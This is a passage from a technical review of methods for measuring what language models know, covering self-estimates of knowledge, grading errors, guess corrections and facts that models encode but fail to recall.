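Borrowing can also work with a trained predictor. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Knowledge Boundary of Vision Large Language Models by Sampling-Based Inference*, graded 30 answers per question from a small model that answers questions about images, and trained a copy of it to predict which questions need a web search. They then used its predictions for larger models. On a mixed set of questions, Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max scored 46.5 out of 100 without searching, 49.3 when it always searched, and 51.1 when it searched only for the 49 per cent of questions that the predictor picked out. This shows that the predictor was useful for choosing when to search. It is weaker evidence about what Qwen-VL-Max knew, since a search can also turn a right answer into a wrong one.

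### Counting agreement instead of correct answers

All of these methods need correct answers at some stage, and for specialist subjects those can be expensive to collect. A tester without them can still check whether a model's answers agree with each other. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, compare $m$ sampled answers with the greedy answer $\tilde{y}$:

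$$\text{agreement}(x)=\frac{\text{number of } y_i \text{ that mean the same as } \tilde{y}}{m}$$

A second language model decides whether two answers mean the same, so "the Boardwalk" and "the Boardwalk club in Manchester" would count as agreeing.

Agreement among 20 samples from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B predicted which answers were correct on TriviaQA with an AUC of 0.90. The average across five collections was 0.74. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where many questions require the model to combine facts from different articles, the AUC was 0.55, little better than guessing. With fewer samples, the average fell only slightly, to 0.73 with ten, 0.71 with five and 0.68 with two.

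Agreement doesn't reflect accuracy when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. If a model always names Belmopan as the capital of Toledo District, its agreement is 1 and its expected accuracy is 0. A tester who looks only at agreement would group this question with those the model always gets right. More sampling can't help, because every new answer will also be Belmopan.

### Asking the model whether it knows

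Asking a model directly whether it knows an answer works badly without special training. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals*, asked Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model to reply yes or no to whether it knew the answer to a question. On TriviaQA, it replied yes to 96.3 per cent of the questions it could answer, but it replied no to only 7.5 per cent of those it couldn't. The probabilities of the tokens in its answers were a better guide. A cut-off on the probability of the least probable token correctly identified 61.8 per cent of the questions it got right and 86.2 per cent of those it got wrong.

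In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) also asked the model a yes-or-no question, but they took a weighted average of the probability of "yes" across many layers and positions in the network. This requires no training and no generated answer. In a test on mathematics problems, it took 0.3 seconds per question, while methods that generate answers took 10 to 180 seconds. The average AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.67 across three models, which is useful for deciding when to look something up but too low for labelling individual facts.

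Training improves these estimates considerably. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues had a model answer each TriviaQA question 30 times and graded the answers. They then trained it to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly, and called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. On tasks it had not trained on, its AUC ranged from 0.93 for arithmetic to 0.61 for guessing the last word of a passage.

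Kadavath and colleagues also checked whether P(IK) reflected the model's own knowledge or just the difficulty of the question. They trained two models with 12 billion parameters on different text and looked at questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on the questions only A got right and 0.41 on those only B got right. Model B's average was 0.48 on the questions only B got right and 0.41 on those only A got right. Each model rated itself higher on the questions that it alone answered correctly, but by only about 0.06, so P(IK) probably depended mostly on how hard the questions were for both models.

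Ni and colleagues developed EliCal, a method that needs far fewer graded questions. It first trains a model to predict its own agreement score on more than 560,000 questions, which doesn't require correct answers. It then adjusts the predictions using the expected accuracy on 1,000 questions. For Qwen2.5 7B, EliCal's average AUC on the five collections was 0.84, compared with 0.73 when training on the 1,000 graded questions alone and 0.86 when all 560,000 were graded. EliCal also reached 0.84 on five other collections that the model had not trained on.

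The agreement scores still require sampling, but only during training, and sampling two answers per question worked as well as sampling twenty. Once trained, the model estimates its chance of being right on a new question without generating an answer. The improvement on 2WikiMultihopQA was especially large, from 0.55 for agreement to 0.82 for EliCal, so the model must have learned something from the graded questions that agreement doesn't capture.

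That lesson may not generalise well. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 afterwards on held-out topics. But on the held-out medical questions, one Qwen model's predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (how strongly it favoured a single option, right or wrong) than with its accuracy, at 0.94 versus 0.81. On arithmetic, where the new questions closely resembled the training questions, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy, at 0.99 versus 0.84.

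So outside its training topics, the model had largely learned to predict whether it would keep choosing the same option, and it was highly confident on many questions it reliably got wrong. EliCal's good results on new collections don't contradict this, since most of those questions also come from Wikipedia and have a similar form. The models Yax and colleagues tested were fairly small, but according to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), leading models also largely fail to express their uncertainty faithfully, even with special prompts.

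Anyone testing a self-estimate also has to collect it separately from the answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) asks the model "do you know this?" and the question itself in separate conversations. If both were in the same conversation, the model might claim to know the answer merely because it had just given one.

### Letting a program write the questions

Every method so far starts from a list of questions. Knowledge Boundary Discovery, which Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, introduced in March 2026, uses reinforcement learning to generate them. A model with 9 billion parameters writes a question, a smaller model answers it, and the program measures the entropy of the answer:

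$$E=-\sum_{w}P(w)\log P(w)$$

Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one word and rises as it spreads the probability over more words. The reward for each question is the absolute change in entropy from the previous question's, $r_t=|E_{t-1}-E_t|$, because Wang and Lu expect entropy to change sharply near the boundary. They count a question as within the boundary if the entropy is at most 40 and beyond it if the entropy is at least 170. Only about 20 per cent of more than 2,000 answers fell in between.

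The examples suggest that the method separates factual questions from open-ended ones more than it separates what the model knows from what it doesn't. "What treaty ended the Russo-Persian War?" scored 26.6 and counts as within the boundary. "Are there limits to human creativity?" scored 211.3 and counts as beyond it. There are many reasonable ways to begin an essay on creativity, so the entropy would be high however much the model knew. Length probably contributes too. The entropy of a single choice among 100,000 tokens can't exceed 11.5 (the natural logarithm of 100,000), so a score of 170 must be a sum over many tokens, and longer answers will tend to score higher.

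A low score doesn't show knowledge either. Russia and Persia fought several wars that ended in different treaties, so the model may answer the first question confidently but about the wrong war. The program can also earn a high reward by alternating between short factual questions and open-ended ones, without ever finding a fact that the model barely knows.

Automatic question writing would still be useful, since a fixed list can reveal gaps only in the subjects someone thought to include. But the program would have to write questions with a single correct answer, and somebody would have to check the answers.

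### What the substitutes inherit from the labels

Grading answers is hard to avoid. The probes, P(IK) and the second stage of EliCal all learn from graded answers. Agreement and token probabilities don't, but researchers still need graded answers to measure how well these methods work, and usually to choose a cut-off. Labels borrowed from tests of another model contain any mistakes the tester made.

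Random mistakes make a method look worse than it is. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the facts labelled known are really unknown, a share $\beta$ of those labelled unknown are really known, and the mistakes have nothing to do with the method's scores. The measured AUC is then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}}=\tfrac{1}{2}+(1-\alpha-\beta)\left(\text{AUC}_{\text{true}}-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If 10 per cent of the labels in each group are wrong, a perfect method will have an AUC of only 0.9. Differences in grading may therefore explain some of the differences between teams' reported AUCs.

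Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because a trained method can learn them. If a grader rejects correct answers whenever the model spells an Arabic name differently from Wikipedia, a probe can learn to recognize questions about such names and predict failure. Its AUC will stay high because the test labels contain the same mistake. A thousand carefully graded questions may therefore be more useful than half a million graded by a crude rule, and EliCal's results suggest that a thousand can be enough.

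## Wrong grades, lucky guesses and learned falsehoods

A grader usually compares the model's answer with a reference answer, the one the question set's makers recorded as correct. A tester who concludes from a passing grade that the model knows the fact is assuming that the grade is right and that the model didn't just guess. A failing grade shows that the model has no answer of its own only if it hasn't learned a false one.

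### Matching words

*The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (2024) describes three ways of matching text. Exact matching accepts only the reference answer. Alias matching also accepts other listed names for the same thing. Fuzzy matching accepts any answer that contains the reference or an alias. Yang and colleagues use a similar rule.

Exact matching works badly when a model answers in full sentences. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) graded answers to 301 questions by hand. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 12.6 per cent by exact matching and 71.4 per cent by human judgment. When the prompt included 64 example questions with short answers, its exact-match score rose to 33.9 per cent but its human score only to 75.8 per cent, so most of the apparent improvement was in format.

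Exact matching is more accurate when the model copies a short answer format. Gekhman and colleagues put four examples in every prompt and checked 100 answers that had failed exact matching. Ninety were wrong, six paraphrased the reference answer, and four gave either more or less detail than the reference.

Fuzzy matching works on full sentences, but it can accept wrong answers that happen to contain the reference text, such as "It wasn't Oasis" for "Oasis" or "1952" for "5". It also rejects correct answers that are missing from the reference. One reference gives Peking as the former name of Beijing, so a grader that matches text will reject Jicheng, which is also correct. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared exact and fuzzy matching with human labels. Of 115 correct answers, exact matching rejected 48 and fuzzy matching rejected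 19. Of 26 wrong answers, exact matching accepted none and fuzzy matching accepted two.

Aijaz and colleagues used fuzzy matching with a long list of aliases, many from Wikipedia's redirects and links between languages. In a pilot, adding aliases raised the number of facts counted as known in English from 6 to 30 out of 200. They also gave no credit for a reference answer that already appeared in the question, since a model could get it right by repeating the question.

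Another language model then regraded 1,080 answers from each of four models. When the answers were weighted to reflect the whole collection, this second grader disagreed with the text matching on 4.6 per cent of answers for Llama and 13.4 per cent for gpt-oss. Most of the disagreements were answers that the text matching had rejected and the second grader accepted. For gpt-oss, these made up 10.7 per cent of all answers, while those accepted only by the text matching made up 2.8 per cent. So the models probably know somewhat more than the text-matching labels indicate, and gpt-oss's lead over Llama is probably larger. The second grader can be wrong too, although two such graders agreed on about 95 per cent of the answers they both graded.

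Asking a question more often doesn't remove these errors. A model that answers "Jicheng" ten times will have an expected accuracy of zero if the grader rejects it every time. The effect of occasional errors depends on how many correct answers are needed for a question to count as known. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 2 per cent of wrong answers at random. If one correct answer in ten is enough, about 18 per cent of the questions that a model never gets right will count as known. If all ten must be correct and the grader wrongly rejects 5 per cent of correct answers, about 40 per cent of the questions that a model always gets right will not count as known. A threshold of six out of eight is much less sensitive to either error.

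### Vague answers and hedged answers

A correct answer can be less specific than the reference. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born. It gave 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958 in different samples. All three dates are wrong, so the expected accuracy is zero, but the year is right and the model had apparently learned it.

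Their solution is to list reference answers in order from most to least specific. An answer that matches any of them counts as correct, and a separate score for informativeness gives less credit to vaguer answers. If the answer matches level $i$ of the list, this score is

$$e^{-\lambda(i-1)}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ penalises vagueness more heavily. They also had a model combine several sampled answers into one that was consistent with all of them, such as "1958". With both changes, accuracy rose by nearly 20 percentage points on average.

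Graders also disagree about hedged answers. Suppose a model replies, "I'm not familiar with the club's history, but it was probably Oasis." Yang and colleagues would classify this as "I don't know" when labelling the question, but count it as "loosely correct" when measuring the model's overall accuracy. Aijaz and colleagues never count a hedged answer as correct. When they checked for false unknowns created by this rule, they found that it affected at most 0.21 per cent of the facts labelled unknown.

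*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) would accept the answer about Oasis because the answer commits to one band. If a model lists several candidates without choosing one, the benchmark records the question as not attempted, so a model can't earn credit by naming many bands.

### Wrong and outdated references

*SimpleQA Verified* is a corrected version of SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). After removing near-duplicates and balancing the topics, Haas and colleagues had 1,218 questions left. They compared the sources for each answer, corrected some references, and removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or had conflicting answers. They also removed 44 numerical questions whose sources differed too much. The score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.0 to 56.5 per cent. (The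 score combines the share of all questions that the model answers correctly with the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly.)

Next, they replaced many exact numbers with ranges. For example, the reference answer for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 had been 8,282, and they now accepted anything from 8,199 to 8,365. This raised Gemini's score to 58.4 per cent on the same 1,073 questions. Finally, they kept only the 1,000 hardest questions, which brought the score back down to 55.6 per cent, so the published result does not show most of the effect of the corrections.

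A question with a wrong reference answer will look hard, because every model that knows the right answer will fail it. If questions are selected because several good models get them wrong, the selected set will therefore contain a higher share of wrong references than the original set, unless someone checks them afterwards.

Reference answers also go out of date. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) avoids this by using only facts that don't change or questions that include a date, such as who was US president in 1995. Older question sets were built less carefully. Feng and colleagues had people look up the facts behind a sample of answers to two popular trivia collections. They estimate that about 30 per cent of the answers previously marked incorrect were factually correct, while only about 4 per cent of those marked correct were wrong.

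### Using another model as the grader

A language model can recognise paraphrases that text matching misses. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that modern models given a reference answer agree with human graders about as well as humans agree with each other, and that even a model with 4 billion parameters is good enough. Without a reference answer, the strongest models tested were biased towards accepting wrong answers, which accounted for more than 80 per cent of their errors.

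A model grading answers against a reference may still rely on what it learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with false ones and told models to grade by the reference they were given. On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6 to 95.3. A grader that ignores false references could help a tester whose references are outdated. But if the grader has learned the same falsehood as the model under test, it might ignore a correct reference.

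Feng and colleagues try to reduce this dependence on both the references and the grader's memory. Their grader accepts any answer that matches the reference and checks the others against Wikipedia passages it finds using only the question. On a scale from 0 to 1, correct answers lost 0.08 on average, compared with 0.20 when a model saw only the references. Wrong answers received 0.07 on average, up from 0.03. This seems a good tradeoff for measuring overall accuracy, but less so for a tester who counts a question as known if even one of ten answers is marked correct.

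### Correcting for guesses

Even with perfect grading, some correct answers will be guesses. Suppose a model knows a share $s$ of the questions and always gets those right. It guesses on the rest, with a chance $g$ of being right each time. Its accuracy is then

$$\text{accuracy}=s+(1-s)g$$

which rearranges to

$$s=\frac{\text{accuracy}-g}{1-g}$$

A random guess is right a quarter of the time on questions with four options. A model with 55 per cent accuracy therefore knows $(0.55-0.25)/0.75$, or 40 per cent, of the answers. It guesses on the other 60 per cent and gets a quarter of those right, which accounts for the remaining 15 points.

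The result depends heavily on $g$. If the model can always rule out two of the four options, $g$ is 0.5, and the same accuracy implies that it knows only 10 per cent of the answers. The formula also assumes that the model never declines to answer. If it does, the tester should work from the wrong answers, because each wrong answer implies $g/(1-g)$ lucky ones:

$$s=\text{accuracy}-\frac{g}{1-g}\times\text{share of wrong answers}$$

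A model that gets 55 per cent right and 15 per cent wrong, and declines the rest, would know 50 per cent.

Learned falsehoods bias the estimate the other way. If the model firmly believes a wrong answer to 10 per cent of the questions, it doesn't guess on those, so fewer of its correct answers come from lucky guesses. If it answers every question and gets 55 per cent right, it would have to know about 43 per cent of the answers instead of 40.

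The formula estimates how many answers the model knows, but it can't identify which ones. Repeated sampling helps only if the guesses vary. On a four-option question, ten independent random guesses include at least one correct answer 94 per cent of the time, so the lenient rule is almost useless there. The chance that all ten are correct is about one in a million. But a model that always picks the second option when it doesn't know will get all ten right whenever that option is correct.

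### The model that always answers "Paris"

A model that answered "Paris" to every question about a capital city would always be right about the capital of France, at any temperature and however the question was worded. It would therefore meet every threshold in this report for knowing the capital of France.

Asking for the capitals of other countries exposes the problem. The model gets about one country in 195 right, the same as someone who always guesses "Paris", so the share of capitals it knows, corrected for guessing, is zero. A tester could also remove the country's name and ask for "the capital of this country". If the model still answers "Paris", its answer doesn't depend on the question naming France.

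Real models are less extreme, and $g$ is hard to estimate when there is no list of options. Removing the name from the question gives a baseline, but it misses guesses based on clues in the name. Yona and colleagues treat "Earth" as a trivial answer to "Where was Fiona Lewis born?", because a model could give it without knowing whom the question is about. They accept "England" as correct but less specific, though a model could guess it from her name alone. Accepting vaguer answers credits some real knowledge that stricter grading would miss, but it also makes guessing easier.

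The chance of a lucky guess also varies between types of question. Gekhman and colleagues did not test this, but their results are what we would expect if guessing mattered. Among questions that asked which country something is located in, 5 per cent were Unknown and 56 per cent were HighlyKnown. Among questions that asked where a person was born, 53 per cent were Unknown and 5 per cent were HighlyKnown. Countries are easier to guess because there are far fewer of them than birthplaces, and because a place name often suggests a language, which hints at the country. But the training text may also mention countries more often, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference is due to luck.

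### Answers worked out from other facts

A model can also get an answer right by working it out. *SimpleQA Verified* includes a question about the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, the actress Ellen Terry. The answer is 30 years. A model may have learned this figure directly, or it may have learned both birth dates and subtracted.

It seems reasonable to say that a model knows the age gap between two people if it can reliably calculate it from dates it knows, as we would say of a person. But the model may not have stored the gap as a separate fact, and its training text might not state it anywhere. Whether the model stored the gap or calculated it matters to a tester who wants to know what it learned from its training text, but not to one who wants to predict correct answers.

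Asking for the two birth dates separately gives some evidence of whether the model calculated the age gap. If it gets both dates right, it could have calculated the gap or memorised it. If it gets the gap right but neither date, it probably didn't calculate the gap. A wrong answer about the gap doesn't show that the model lacks the dates, because a model can know a birth date and still fail a simple question about it, as Allen-Zhu and Li's models showed.

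Haas and colleagues used a language model to classify their questions and found that 3.7 per cent required reasoning and 7.3 per cent required several steps. These figures don't count questions that don't require inference but that a model could still answer that way, for example by guessing Oasis because the Boardwalk was in Manchester. Unlike subtracting two correct dates, that inference could easily have led to the wrong band, so it is closer to a lucky guess than to knowledge.

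### When the model has learned something false

If a model's training text repeats a popular error, the model may give the wrong answer every time. Its expected accuracy on that question is then zero, the same as for a model that invents a different wrong answer on each attempt.

Yang and colleagues assume that invention is the more likely explanation only for general trivia, not for TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to reveal whether models repeat common human falsehoods. They did not test this assumption, but the two explanations lead to different predictions. Invented answers should vary between samples, while a learned falsehood should recur.

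Most of the wrong answers in published examples look made up. Llama 2 gave four different answers to the question about Jacqueline du Pré's husband. PaLM 2 placed Benedict, which is in Hubbard County, Minnesota, in Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. But these few examples can't show how common each kind of error is.

A model can repeat a wrong answer without having learned a falsehood. A model that answers every question with "Paris" will always name it as the capital of Spain, but it has no particular belief about Spain. A tester could check for this by changing the subject of the question and seeing whether the answer changes. The tester could also ask related questions, since a model that has learned the falsehood that Sydney is the capital of Australia should also tend to place the Australian parliament there.

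Feng and colleagues' results suggest another problem with the assumption. If about 30 per cent of the answers marked wrong in a trivia collection are actually correct, many apparent errors are neither inventions nor falsehoods. Others may be outdated answers that were true when the model's training text was written.

The assumption is most plausible for obscure facts. A model is unlikely to learn a specific falsehood about a minor local musician, because few people write anything about such musicians. The assumption is least plausible for subjects that attract popular myths, such as health and history, where the training text may contain the same error thousands of times.

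Yang and colleagues distinguish honesty, which means saying what you believe, from truthfulness, which means saying what is true. Their procedure for training a model to be honest teaches it to reply "I don't know" when it firmly believes a falsehood. That reply is better for users than the false answer, but it isn't honest by Yang and colleagues' own definition, because the model does have a belief about the question.

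### What philosophers would require

Philosophers have long argued that a true answer is not enough for knowledge. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapt five philosophical definitions to language models. They say a model believes a claim if it gives the claim high confidence compared with the alternatives. The share of correct answers is a rough measure of this.

| Definition, with the philosopher they cite | A model knows a claim if | What a test of correct answers can establish |
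|---|---|---|
| Coherent true belief (Sartwell) | the claim is true, and the model believes it and everything it implies, and nothing that contradicts it | Truth and belief, but only a sample of the implications |
| Justified true belief (Nozick) | the claim is true, and the model believes it and has some justification | Truth and belief, but not justification |
| Knowledge as a basic concept (Williamson) | the claim is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Nothing, unless the bank includes whatever the model says |
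| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | the claim is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | Truth and belief, but not the cause of the belief |
| Predictive belief (Austin) | the model probably believes the true claim, and this leads to correct answers on relevant matters | Most of it, if the test includes those other matters |

Ordinary tests of correctness come closest to the last definition, but they usually ask about one fact at a time. To apply that definition, a tester who asks where Oasis first played would also have to ask which city the venue was in, and perhaps whether the band had played anywhere earlier. If knowledge means only that the model says something, every answer counts as knowledge, including false ones, so Fierro and colleagues recommend against that definition.

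They illustrate the differences with Meta's Llama 3 8B and the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model said that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. They conclude that the model lacks coherent true belief, because its answers contradict each other, but has justified true belief, because it could explain step by step why a platypus is a mammal. But the contradiction may be partly due to the question. Many people who know about platypuses would also say no if asked whether mammals lay eggs, meaning that mammals generally don't.

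A model that always answers "Paris" has a true and confident belief about the capital of France. It fails the coherence requirement if it also says that Paris is the capital of Spain and that no two countries share a capital. It has no justification for its answer, and would say "Paris" whether or not that was true. A tester who asked only about France would miss these problems.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Intellectual virtue was the most popular definition among the philosophers. 62 per cent of them agreed with it, as did 57 per cent of the computer scientists. Sixty per cent of the philosophers disagreed with the predictive definition, although the survey's use of the word "useful" may have put some of them off. Eleven per cent of the philosophers and 34 per cent of the computer scientists said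 that language models know things now.

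## Facts a model holds but does not produce

A model may have stored the right answer to a question even when its response is correctly graded as wrong. A fact is encoded if the model's parameters hold it, whether or not the model can produce it when asked. A wrong answer about an encoded fact is a recall failure. To find recall failures, researchers either look for the right answer inside the model or check whether the model produces it when given help that an ordinary question lacks. The hard part is making sure that the help didn't supply the answer.

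### Right answers that never come out

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge in a way that doesn't depend on what the model generates. Take a question $q$, a set $A$ of correct answers (including paraphrases) and a set $W$ of plausible wrong ones, and give every answer a score $S$ for how likely it is to be right. The model's knowledge is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

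$$K(q)=\frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{w\in W}\mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a)>S(q,w)\right]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the correct answer scores higher and 0 otherwise. The full definition averages $K$ over every phrasing of the question, though the experiment used only one.

The result depends on whether the scores are external or internal. External scores use only the model's token probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer or the probability of "True" when the tester asks whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe, which reads the model's internal state after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher $K$ than any external score.

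One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Google's Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, perhaps because BMW makes an engine called the B58. "Volvo" got 0.012, and "Volvo Buses", the reference answer, got almost zero. Pairing each of these two correct answers with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs. "Volvo" has a higher probability than three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" has a higher probability than none, so $K$ is 3/8. $K$ is 5/8 with the "True" score and 1 with the probe, which ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

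Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They drew 1,000 answers to each question at temperature 1, had another model grade them, and added the reference answer if it was missing. The probe measured more knowledge than any external score did, for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, so if the best external score gave a $K$ of 0.5, the probe would give about 0.7. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama.

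The model got 56 per cent of the questions wrong in all 1,000 attempts. On 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer even though the model had never generated it. The share falls to 7.2 per cent when counting only questions where the model gave no correct answer in any wording and the reference answer had a probability below 1 per cent. This is about one in eight of the questions that the model got wrong every time.

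A model's failure to produce facts it holds also limits what a developer can gain from sampling. Greedy decoding got 21.2 per cent of the questions right, and choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised that to 23.7 per cent. It would have been 32.0 per cent if the reference answer had always been among the candidates.

The probe probably didn't learn these facts from its own training questions. There were about 2,000 of them, separate from the test questions, and the researchers checked that they didn't give away the test answers. The probe could still have picked up general tendencies, for instance that a large record label is more likely to be the right answer than a small one. But the wrong answers were mostly plausible too, since they came from the model's own samples. And the correct examples in training were answers that the model had produced by greedy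 decoding, so a probe that merely recognized the model's most likely answers would have ranked a never-sampled answer low.

Luck could explain some cases. With 20 wrong answers on the list, a random ranking would put the right one first about one time in 21. One in eight is well above that, and luck would explain even less with longer lists. A larger reservation is that an answer can rank first with a low score. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.465, so it rated even the top answer as slightly more likely wrong than right. It seems fair to say that the model held information favouring Volvo over BMW, but "perfect knowledge", the researchers' term for a $K$ of 1, sounds like more than that.

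### Putting the fact back in its passage

A probe needs access to a model's internal states, which outsiders don't have for closed models. Calderon and colleagues use only the model's answers to the cut-off passages and ordinary questions described in the first section. They took 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. One passage describes the Scottish band Love and Money, names three musicians who formed it "along with bassist", and stops just before "Bobby Paterson". Two of the four ordinary questions about this fact ask for the bassist, and the other two ask for the band.

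The researchers tested 13 models, drawing eight answers to each question, with and without reasoning. The table shows six of the models and gives each figure as a share of all facts.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled without reasoning | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 72% | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 62% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 66% | 10% | 20% |
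| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 36% | 9% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43% | 10% | 4% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14% | 1% | 1% | 13% |

The strongest models encode 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning they fail to recall between a quarter and a third of them. As the Gemma models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts they did not encode fell from 85 to 23 per cent, but the share they encoded and never recalled rose from 13 to 32 per cent.

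The best models missed rare facts mostly because they failed to recall facts they had encoded. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6 per cent of the encoded facts in the first group and 63.3 per cent in the second.

Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 could answer the direct questions for 82.9 per cent of the facts it encoded and the reversed ones for 74 per cent. But when the models chose from four options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a recall failure and that the models hold the link in both directions. This is plausible, although a model can sometimes pick the right option by ruling out the others.

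Some of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on at least one of two passage tasks, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four ordinary questions correctly. A model that passes each of these six tests 90 per cent of the time, independently, would appear to encode 99 per cent of the facts ($1-0.1^2$) and know only 66 per cent ($0.9^4$), even though the passages make no difference to its success rate. The real tests aren't independent, since two wordings of a question usually succeed or fail together, so the definitions must account for a smaller gap than this.

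GPT-5's results on the direct questions give a cleaner comparison, because they require the same answer as the passage tasks. The model fails these questions for about 17 per cent of the facts it encodes. Even this figure is a little too high, because GPT-5 had to pass both direct questions but only one of the passage tasks.

The passage could also help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to remove facts that a reader could guess from the passage, and they turned reasoning off for the passage tasks so that the models couldn't work out the answers. The smallest Gemma passed for only 14 per cent of the facts, so a weak model can guess few of them from the passages. A stronger model can guess more from the same hints. Testing the stronger models on passages about events after their training ended would show how much of their 95 or 98 per cent could be guesswork.

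### Supplying the start of the answer

The first token of the answer is a much smaller hint than a passage. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with between 270 million and 72 billion parameters, on trivia questions. It then repeated the questions with the first token of the correct answer already in place, which for Bobby Paterson might be "Bobby". The single token corrected between 22 and 49 per cent of the models' errors, and more than 40 per cent in 13 of the 16 models. For Llama 3.1 70B, it corrected 46.7 per cent of the errors but spoiled 4.2 per cent of the answers that had been right.

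It's easy to see why a first token would help even a model that is mostly guessing. If the right answer $a$ begins with token $t_1$, its probability once that token is in place is

$$P(a\mid q,t_1)=\frac{P(a\mid q)}{P(t_1\mid q)}$$

Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 1 per cent, and all the answers that begin with the same token add up to 1.5 per cent. Giving the model that token raises the probability of the right answer to about 67 per cent. The original 1 per cent could have come from a faint trace of the fact or from a guess, and the increase doesn't show which. Sok and colleagues make the same point with the 1900 Olympics. Anyone told that the host city begins with "P" might say Paris.

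The experiments excluded single-token answers, because the hint would be the whole answer. A random first token lowered every model's accuracy, by 23 percentage points on average. In checks on Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, and a neutral opening phrase made no difference. So the hint helps only when the token is correct. But a correct token would also help a model that was guessing, and none of these controls can rule out guessing.

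Their best control swaps first tokens between pairs of questions with the same type of answer, such as a place or a date. They tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's answer. They used only questions where the correct token was not among the model's leading candidates, and only pairs where the model had given the two tokens about the same probability. If a token only narrowed the choice of answers, the model should be about equally confident after either one. Instead, it was more confident after the correct token in 60 to 67 per cent of cases, depending on the model, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

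This is good evidence that the models hold something relevant about many of these questions, though not necessarily the fact itself. The answers fell into only seven types, so a question about a French city might be paired with one about an English city, and "P" would fit the first question better for anyone who knows that Paris is in France. But the preference remained when the researchers used finer types with Llama 3.1 8B.

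Reasoning tends to recover the same answers as the hint. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned before answering, with no hint, at least one of 16 attempts was right for 77 per cent of the errors that the hint had corrected, compared with 59 per cent of all its errors. We would expect this overlap if the model had stored the answers, but also if some answers are just easier to guess, since 16 attempts give the model many chances to guess.

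The results depend heavily on what counts as an error. Sok and colleagues counted a question as failed after one greedy answer, so their errors include many that the model would have got right on another try. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, asked six open models for the word that fits a definition and gave a hint only after 21 failures. When asked for the word for the belief that countries should manage their international relations independently, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times. When told that the word begins with "u", it answered "unilateralism" in all 20 samples.

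The models got 20 more attempts, without a hint, at the English words they had failed to name, and produced the right word at least once for 11.2 per cent of them. With the correct first letter, the figure was 61.6 per cent, and with a wrong letter it was 4.8 per cent. Xia and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models retrieved the word or searched through words beginning with that letter for one that fit the definition. The difference may not matter much to a tester, because a model can't find a word in such a search unless it has stored the word in some form.

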